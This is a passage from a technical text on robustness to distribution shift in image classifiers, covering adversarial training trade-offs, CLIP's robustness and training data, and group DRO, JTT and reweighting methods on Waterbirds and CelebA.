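Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\delta$ for the change to the image. The set $\Delta$ often contains every change that alters no pixel value by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. Each training step first searches for a change that raises the loss, then adjusts the model to lower the loss on the altered image. The search makes training considerably slower.

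Adversarial training uses the worst-case loss within each image's own uncertainty set. But it minimizes the average of these losses over images, so a rare kind of image gets no more weight than in ordinary training.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that in some cases no training method can avoid this. Their example has two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and $d+1$ features:

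$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal N(\eta y, 1)$$

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the others is nearly useless on its own, because its mean differs from zero by only 0.03 while its standard deviation is 1. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time, and ordinary training will therefore use the average.

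Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. This is far too little to turn the first feature from +1 into −1, but enough to move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, including those that combine both kinds of feature. If a classifier errs on at most a share $\delta$ of unaltered cases, its accuracy under attack is at most

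$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Any classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered cases can be right on at most 19% of cases under attack. The first feature is misleading in 5% of unaltered cases, and the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, because its errors make up only 1% of all cases. Under attack, the 95% of cases with a correct first feature look exactly like unaltered cases of the opposite label with a misleading first feature. The classifier gets such a case right only if it gets the matching unaltered case wrong, which happens at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

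A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. In this example, robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by about 5 points, and collecting more data does not reduce this loss, because the trade-off would remain even if the distribution were known perfectly.

It is less clear whether real images have this structure. People seem to recognise objects accurately without being misled by tiny pixel changes, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. In their experiments, adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it with the full training sets.

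Part of the cost in practice may still come from having too little data. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge earlier work showing that robust training can need more examples than ordinary training. Unlabelled images may help as well, for a reason that a result by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, makes clear. They split the error under attack into two parts:

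$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after a small change. Checking whether a small change alters a prediction doesn't require the correct label, so a developer can train for stable predictions on unlabelled images. Another option is *self-training*, in which a model labels extra images and a new model learns from them. Taori and colleagues note that this has improved robustness to attacks. More data of either kind can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness where a shortage of data causes it, but cannot remove it where small changes to an image can alter the most predictive features.

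### Robust training on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested whether adversarial training also helps with changes that nobody designed. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had some feature intended to make them robust, such as adversarial training or altered training images. They distinguished *synthetic* shifts, in which researchers modify existing images, from *natural* shifts, in which unmodified images come from a different source.

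Robustness to synthetic shifts predicted very little about robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. This is understandable, since two photographs of the same kind of object differ by far more than the tiny pixel changes in $\Delta$. Adversarial training therefore prepares a model for a worst case that it doesn't meet in use.

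Adversarial training did help with some natural shifts. One test scores a model on the worst of about twenty neighbouring video frames that people would see as nearly identical. On two such datasets, adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But adversarial training had lowered their general accuracy so much that adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common network, still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on the hardest frames than the ordinary version. The results were better on ImageNet-R, a set of *renditions* such as paintings and sculptures, where one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points.

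Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped across several natural shifts, and it was unreliable. On ImageNetV2, a model trained with 300 million extra images reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Quantity alone was not enough, since another model trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

Taori and colleagues could not find any ImageNet models trained with distributionally robust optimisation, so their results provide little evidence about methods that reweight images or groups. They cite a comparison by other researchers in which ordinary empirical risk minimisation matched or beat eight methods designed to generalise to new kinds of data. Pfohl and colleagues found a similar pattern with hospital records.

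### CLIP rises above the line

A model called CLIP achieved a much larger gain. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. It is trained with a *contrastive* objective, which brings the two lists closer together when the image and text belong together and pushes them apart when they don't.

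To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a payphone", and CLIP selects the class whose caption is closest to the image. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the benchmark. Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on seven natural shifts, on which a typical ImageNet model makes about five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under these shifts by up to 75%.

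Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier to the output of its unchanged image network, using the ImageNet training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose noticeably on ImageNetV2 but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 3.8 points on ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed from varied viewpoints against varied backgrounds. Minimising average loss on ImageNet improved the model mainly on images collected the way ImageNet was.

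CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so its results didn't show which difference mattered. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separately examined five possible causes of its robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Earlier tests with random subsets of the same data | No change |
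| Captions during training | CLIP and an ordinary classifier, trained on the same ImageNet photographs | About the same for both |
| Wording of the captions at test time | More than 100 combinations of wording | No real gain |
| Contrastive objective | Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images alone | Little or none |
| Training distribution | Models trained on Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet | Clear gain |

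"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" (Fang et al., 2022) tested the effect of captions by recovering the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. It compared a model trained on the images with this text to one trained on the same images with class labels. The two models were about equally robust to distribution shift for their level of ImageNet accuracy, and both were far less robust than the original CLIP.

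They then tried to match CLIP's robustness without training on language. Using 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, they first trained a network on the images alone. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept the 1.7 million photographs whose caption contained exactly one, and used that name as the label. The resulting classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million photographs and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

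Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions matter mainly because they make it easy to collect varied images without needing consistent labels. Their experiments support this well for the models the researchers trained, but those models were much less accurate than the original CLIP. The researchers also could not vary the original's training data, which OpenAI has not released. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

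### Whether CLIP had already seen the test conditions

Varied training data could have made CLIP robust by teaching it features that work on unfamiliar kinds of image. Alternatively, its 400 million web images could have included so many sketches and paintings that these were already familiar to CLIP when it was tested on them.

Radford and colleagues looked for near-duplicates of images from 35 test sets in CLIP's training data and found a median overlap of 2.2%. They estimated that the overlap raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any test set, so copies of test images are not the main explanation for CLIP's accuracy.

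In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed training images that resembled the test images, even if they weren't duplicates. They started with about 200 million captioned web images from the public LAION collection, after removing duplicates, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch, about 8.3 million in total. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on sketches, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full set. The trend among ImageNet models predicts about 14% at the same standard accuracy, so close resemblance explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

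But deleting sketches of dogs that resemble the test images leaves sketches of cats and cars. Mayilvahanan and other colleagues found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of a similarly filtered collection. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried to remove all renditions (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the full collection. With a strict threshold, this produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

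Researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on collections of 57 million images that differed in how many renditions they contained. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which mixed renditions and natural images.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
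| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions, and almost none on natural images, when its training data contained no renditions. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural photographs would probably not make up for the missing renditions.

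This supports Fang and colleagues' finding that the training distribution matters, but gives a less optimistic reason for it. Much of CLIP's robustness to renditions came from having web training data that included the kind of image ImageNet lacked. Replacing 13 million of the 57 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

Natural photographs still helped the model with renditions, because the more of them a training set contained, the fewer renditions the model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The best overall results came from mixtures with at least a quarter renditions, while renditions make up roughly 8% to 14% of the web collection. Under Rolf and colleagues' error model, a scarce group likewise gets more than its natural share of the training set.

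The experiment tests only one change of style. On shifts between different kinds of natural photograph, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the model trained without renditions was about as robust as one trained on the full web collection. This robustness may also come from coverage, since web photographs show objects from many angles and against many backgrounds. That is difficult to test, because removing one angle or background from millions of images is much harder than removing sketches. Web data doesn't cover everything, and *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP is not robust to synthetic shifts or adversarial attacks.

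### Where the line breaks

A small mathematical model by Miller and colleagues helps explain when a straight line should appear. Two classes form round clouds of points with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The shift rescales the means, changes the spread of the clouds by a factor $\gamma$, and moves the means in a random direction $\Delta$ (here a direction, not the set of pixel changes above). For a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions,

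$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

where $\alpha$ is the rescaling of the means, and the deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier uses, so the shift harms all classifiers in the same predictable way.

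The line can fail if the direction is not random relative to the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose the direction that reduces its accuracy most, so models with equal standard accuracy can differ widely under attack. A model can also rise above the line, as CLIP did on renditions, by learning from extra training data that contains information about the direction.

How well the line fits also depends on how the noise is correlated across pixels. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise of equal variance to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves.

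The linear relationship also failed to hold on Camelyon17, a medical dataset in which models look for tumours in tissue samples and the shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. This variation, another case of underspecification, remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs, but heavily altering the training images reduced it.

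A better standard score can even go with a worse score elsewhere. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can reach at most 76% accuracy under attack, and one with 99% can reach at most 19%, because any gain above 95% has to come from the fragile features.

The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues that scored best at the training hospitals appeared to score worst in Indiana, a similar pattern but without an adversary. However, each network had its own training set, so their scores are not points on a single line like those of Miller and colleagues.

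## Waterbirds: training for the worst group

Group DRO did little to improve Pfohl and colleagues' hospital models. The best evidence that it can help comes from datasets where researchers know the spurious correlation in advance and can label every example with its group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built one such dataset, Waterbirds, to test the method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

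The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of existing photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of ocean, lake or forest. A network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a network can classify most training images correctly from the background alone. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The other group sizes in the table are estimates from the 95% split, and the accuracies come from a network that Liu and colleagues trained by ERM.

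| Group | Training images | Test accuracy under ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

The average accuracy is 97.3% when each group is weighted by its share of the training set. The network misclassifies more than a quarter of the birds on unusual backgrounds, but such birds make up only 5% of the training images. The test set has half of each kind of bird on each background, because it would otherwise contain too few of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

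Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images. The network has to tell blond hair from dark hair, and hair color is spuriously correlated with gender. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images, less than 1% of the total.

### The group DRO algorithm

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group by solving

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

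where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $L_g$ is the mean loss in group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are at least 0 and sum to 1. The algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Choose one of the $m$ groups at random, all with the same probability, and draw a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the network's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size. Then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
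3. Change the parameters to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta\, \ell$.

Suppose $\eta_q$ is 0.5, which is large enough to make the changes visible. The first draw is a waterbird on land, and the network misclassifies it with a loss of 2.0. Its group's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.25 × e¹ = 0.680. The weights now sum to 1.430, and dividing by this total reduces the group's weight to 0.475. The second draw is a landbird on land with a loss of only 0.1, so its group's weight rises by a factor of e^0.05, or about 5%, before rescaling.

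| | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Each of the other two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After the first update | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| After the second update | 0.471 | 0.182 | 0.173 |

The first example's gradient is multiplied by 0.475 and the second's by 0.182. If the two gradients were equally large, the waterbird would change the parameters 2.6 times as much. As the network improves on waterbirds on land, their loss falls, their weight grows more slowly, and weight shifts towards whichever group now has the highest loss.

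The sampling step also matters because it balances the groups before the algorithm adjusts any weights. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training images but a quarter of the samples drawn.

An earlier version of group DRO chose the group with the worst average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual update takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training. They prove that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps when the loss is convex, but the guarantee does not extend to neural networks, whose losses are non-convex.

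### Why the method needs strong regularisation

*Regularisation* is any restriction that makes a model fit its training data less closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds, an $\ell_2$ penalty and early stopping. The penalty adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters, and they raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they trained the network on each image once, instead of 300 times on Waterbirds or 50 times on CelebA. All the networks had been pretrained on other images.

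| Dataset and training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
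| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, both methods classify practically every training image correctly, including those in the worst group. The two objectives then become almost the same. If $\bar L$ is the mean training loss over all $n$ examples and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group,

$$\bar L \;\le\; \max_g L_g \;\le\; \frac{n}{n_{\min}}\, \bar L$$

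The second inequality holds because a group's total loss can't exceed the total loss of the whole training set. On Waterbirds, $n/n_{\min}$ is 4,795/56, or about 86. Once the mean training loss is 0.0001, no group's mean training loss can be above 0.0086, leaving almost no loss for group DRO to reduce. The errors appear only on new images, where the network does worse on the groups with few training examples.

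A strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every training image. With ERM, the errors fall in the rare groups, since misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land would add only 1.2 percentage points to the training error. Training accuracy on the worst group falls to 35.7% with ERM but stays at 97.5% with group DRO. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy in each group, so good training accuracy carries over to new images.

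Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO doesn't help without this regularisation. Their CelebA results fit this exactly, but on Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher than ERM's under standard settings, although both had perfect training accuracy. This is possible because two networks that fit every training example can still make different predictions on new ones.

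Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they chose by trial. The added term is larger for smaller groups, so training gives them more weight than their loss alone would. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

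The kind of regularisation that works depends on the network. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a language model on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are misleadingly common in the contradictions. A stronger penalty did not help, but with early stopping, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

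### Training without group labels

CVaR training, which minimises the mean loss over the hardest fraction of examples, needs no group labels for the training set. Neither does Just Train Twice (JTT), a retraining method from Liu and colleagues. JTT first trains a network by ERM for a limited number of steps, so that it learns the easy correlation but doesn't memorise the exceptions. The training images that this network misclassifies form the *error set*. JTT then trains a second network on all the images, repeating each image in the error set a fixed number of times.

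| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CVaR | 96.0% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 64.4% |
| JTT | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The error set on Waterbirds contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land (about 49 of 56). These made up 19% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Roughly half of the error set was waterbirds on water, for which the background is a reliable clue. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer label, at 23% of the images. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

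When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the set with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. This suggests that JTT works mainly by changing the proportions of the groups, as balanced sampling does, but with guessed groups instead of known ones.

CVaR training did worse partly because it keeps changing which examples it emphasises. As the network improves on one set of hard images, another set becomes the hardest. During training on Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the emphasised images varied between 1% and 10%. JTT also did worse when Liu and colleagues recomputed its error set more often. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes through the data and 88.6% with one every 50.

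### When reweighting ends at the same model

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that gives each training example a weight, takes a step to reduce the weighted loss, and perhaps changes the weights before the next step. These methods include importance weighting, CVaR training and group DRO, as well as ERM, which keeps the weights equal and fixed. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the weights do not affect the final model.

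The simplest result is for a linear model, $f(x) = \langle \theta, x \rangle$, with squared error. It has more parameters than training examples, and no example's input is a weighted sum of the others. Each training step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \big(f^{(t)}(x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

Whatever the weights $q_i^{(t)}$ are, each step is a linear combination of the training inputs. The parameters therefore always differ from their starting point by such a combination, and exactly one point of this form fits all the examples. If the training error goes to zero, every method converges to that point.

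Suppose a model with three parameters starts at (0, 0, 0) and trains on two examples, the input (1, 0, 0) with answer 1 and the input (0, 1, 0) with answer −1. Training ends at (1, −1, 0) however the examples are weighted. Giving the second example ten times the weight only makes the second parameter reach −1 sooner. In a small experiment with five images of a handwritten 0 and one of a handwritten 1, Zhai and colleagues found that ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

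The result extends to fully connected neural networks with squared error, provided that the network is extremely wide, the learning rate is small, training continues indefinitely and every example's weight settles at a positive value. As the width grows, the network's predictions approach those of an ERM network with the same starting point. If regularisation is mild enough that the training loss can still fall below $\varepsilon$, the two networks' predictions differ by at most a multiple of $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

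For classification, Zhai and colleagues use the logistic loss, which approaches zero as a correct prediction becomes more confident but never reaches it. A linear classifier's parameters therefore keep growing during training, but their direction approaches that of the *max-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The weights on the training examples do not affect this direction. Their similar result for wide networks requires regularisation and applies only to inputs that are not too close to the boundary.

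This theory supports Sagawa and colleagues' claim that regularisation has to be strong enough to lower training accuracy, but it is less useful for predicting what happens in practice. Their image network was not extremely wide and fully connected, and they trained it for a limited time, which may explain how group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds despite a perfect fit. The theory also doesn't cover discarding examples, because a discarded example has a weight of zero. Cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 images could therefore produce a different model even after unlimited training, whereas repeating the rare images could not.

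Zhai and colleagues suggest three ways to avoid this result. A developer can collect more data or start from a better pretrained network, since the final model depends on both. The developer can also require the classifier to be more confident on small groups, or replace the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly. Under the logistic loss, an example with ten times the weight needs a margin (the confidence of the correct prediction) about 2.3 larger to reach the same weighted loss. This fixed difference becomes negligible as margins grow without limit. If the loss instead falls as 1 divided by the margin, the same example needs ten times the margin, so the weight continues to matter.

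### Balanced data and retraining the last layer

Since group DRO samples all groups equally often, part of its benefit could come from the sampling alone. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training networks on balanced samples without adjusting the weight on each group's loss, and they tuned the regularisation separately for each method.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
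|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, balanced sampling provided most of the improvement. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because training put too much emphasis on the rare group. Balanced sampling fixes the group weights in advance, regardless of how hard each group is to learn. For convex losses, some fixed weighting gives the same model as worst-case training, but finding it is as hard as solving the worst-case problem. For non-convex losses, there may be no such weighting. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

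In 2022, Idrissi and colleagues argued that simple data balancing is competitive with more complicated methods on worst-group accuracy. Balancing is easier to tune, but discarding images until the groups are equal would leave 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, which is very few for training a whole network.

Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) proposed training the network with ordinary ERM, then using the small balanced set to retrain only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction. If this works, the ERM network must already have learned to recognise the birds, and its mistakes come from the last layer relying too much on the background.

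Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) compare last-layer retraining with group DRO in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining reached 90.2% accuracy on the worst group, against 90.6% for group DRO, and had a higher average accuracy (97.0% against 92.7%). On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was much lower than group DRO's (80.7% against 89.3%). This version of last-layer retraining reused training images, whereas the method usually relies on a balanced set of held-out images. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, report 87.5% for last-layer retraining on CelebA.

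### Results on broader benchmarks

The DomainBed and WILDS benchmarks compare robust training methods on many datasets. According to Zhai and colleagues, in most cases on both benchmarks, no reweighting method improved on ERM. They add that early stopping lets such methods beat ERM on some easy tasks, but that the methods still bring no significant improvement in real applications.

The disagreement is partly about which kind of shift a method should handle. DomainBed tests models on kinds of data that were absent from training, such as drawings when the training set had only photographs. Group DRO protects only against changes in the proportions of groups already in the training data, so there is no particular reason to expect it to help with groups that are missing.

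WILDS includes shifts of both kinds. On CivilComments, its dataset for flagging toxic comments, Liu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 57.4% for ERM, 69.3% for JTT and 69.9% for group DRO. These are large gains on real comments, but Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and harmless comments does about as well as group DRO. The result therefore supports correcting the imbalance more than it supports worst-case training.

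### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO also assumes that each group's training examples are typical of the group, which may be far from true when a group has only 56 images. Jo and colleagues tested this by changing the images in the smallest groups. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, but all of those in the test set do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy dropped from 89.3% to 59.8%.

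Their own method adds a second worst case inside each group. Before each weight update, it takes the features that the network computes just before its last layer and shifts them in the direction that raises the loss. The largest permitted shift is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so on Waterbirds the limit is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. The method then updates the weights and parameters as group DRO does, and setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives group DRO. On the altered CelebA it reached 72.1%, with an average accuracy of 91.3% against group DRO's 92.4%.

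Jo and colleagues ran the same test on Waterbirds, putting only waterfowl, such as ducks, in the training set's smallest group and only seabirds in the test set's. Group DRO unexpectedly scored higher on this split than on the original data, 91.7% against 90.6%, because the dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. With correct labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original data, so the shift lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points. Correcting the labels raised the score on the original data by 3.5 points, which is more than the difference between many published Waterbirds scores.

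Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use a similar objective but alter the training examples instead of the network's features. They search for the altered version of each example that maximizes the loss minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change. This can represent changes anywhere in the input, but it requires a separate search for every example at each training step.

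Neither approach specifies how much change to guard against. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) learn this amount for each group from a validation set and fit the network's last layer on the training set. On the altered CelebA, their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 72.4% for Jo and colleagues' method in the same tests.

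However, most of this gain does not come from learning the amount of protection. A version of the method with no protection inside groups reached 77.0%, and one that tried a few fixed amounts reached 82.5%. The method also trains all the earlier layers of the network on the validation set, so it learns from labelled images that group DRO uses only for choosing settings. Its average accuracy was about 2.6 points lower than group DRO's on CelebA and about 9 points lower on an altered version of CivilComments.

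### Group labels for choosing the settings

Methods that train without group labels usually still need some to choose settings such as the number of training steps. Liu and colleagues normally chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which they could calculate only because the validation images had group labels. They then repeated the selection using average accuracy, as someone without group labels would have to.

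| Worst-group test accuracy | Settings chosen for the worst group | Settings chosen for the average |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, Waterbirds | 75.9% | 62.0% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| CVaR, CelebA | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| JTT, CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without the labels, both methods did worse than the ERM networks in Liu and colleagues' main comparison. Liu and colleagues had also chosen those networks' settings for worst-group accuracy. Choosing settings by average accuracy favours weak regularisation and long training, and the methods stop helping under those conditions.

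JTT needs only a few labels, though. On Waterbirds it did as well with 119 labelled validation images as with ten times as many, but with about 60 its worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the Waterbirds validation set is also unusually convenient, because each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. A validation set split off at random from the training data would have very few waterbirds on land, which would make the choice of settings noisier.

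The main methods differ in where they need group labels:

| Method | Training examples with group labels | Labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling, group DRO | All | Validation set |
| CVaR, JTT | None | Validation set |
| Last-layer retraining | Those used to retrain the layer | Validation set |
| Jo and colleagues | All | Validation set |
| Shen and colleagues, main version | All | Validation set, which also trains the network |
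| Shen and colleagues, version for unlabelled data | None | 3% to 15% of the validation set |

Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as smiling, which produced 64 groups instead of four. Group DRO then reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. Choosing the attributes still required someone to suspect that gender, or something closely related to it, was the problem.

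### Unequal groups that work as well as equal ones

If a developer can choose which data to collect, equal groups may not be necessary. Pan and colleagues examine this with a mathematical model in which a classifier sees two features, which we can think of as the bird and the background. Each feature follows a bell curve around one of two opposite values. The numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how clearly the bird and the background show in their features, and $\tau$ is how much the classifier relies on the background relative to the bird. Writing $y$ for the kind of bird and $a$ for the background, both +1 or −1, the accuracy in a group works out as

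$$\text{acc}_{y,a} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + \tau\, y a\, m_2 + y b}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

where $b$ is the classifier's general preference for one label and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With $m_1 = m_2 = 2$, no preference and $\tau = 0.5$, accuracy is 97.1% when the background matches the bird and 73.6% when it doesn't, much like ERM on Waterbirds. With $\tau = 0$ it is 92.1% in every group.

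Pan and colleagues calculated the average accuracy over the four groups for 117,649 training mixes. The mix with equal proportions of each group gave 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%, and some of these were far from equal.

Unequal groups do not always make a classifier less accurate. Suppose that half the training images show waterbirds and that 90% of both kinds of bird are on water. The four groups then have shares of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. The background doesn't help identify the bird, so the best classifier ignores it and is as accurate as one trained on equal groups. Zech and colleagues relied on the same principle when they gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate. The hospitals could have supplied different numbers of patients as long as those rates matched.

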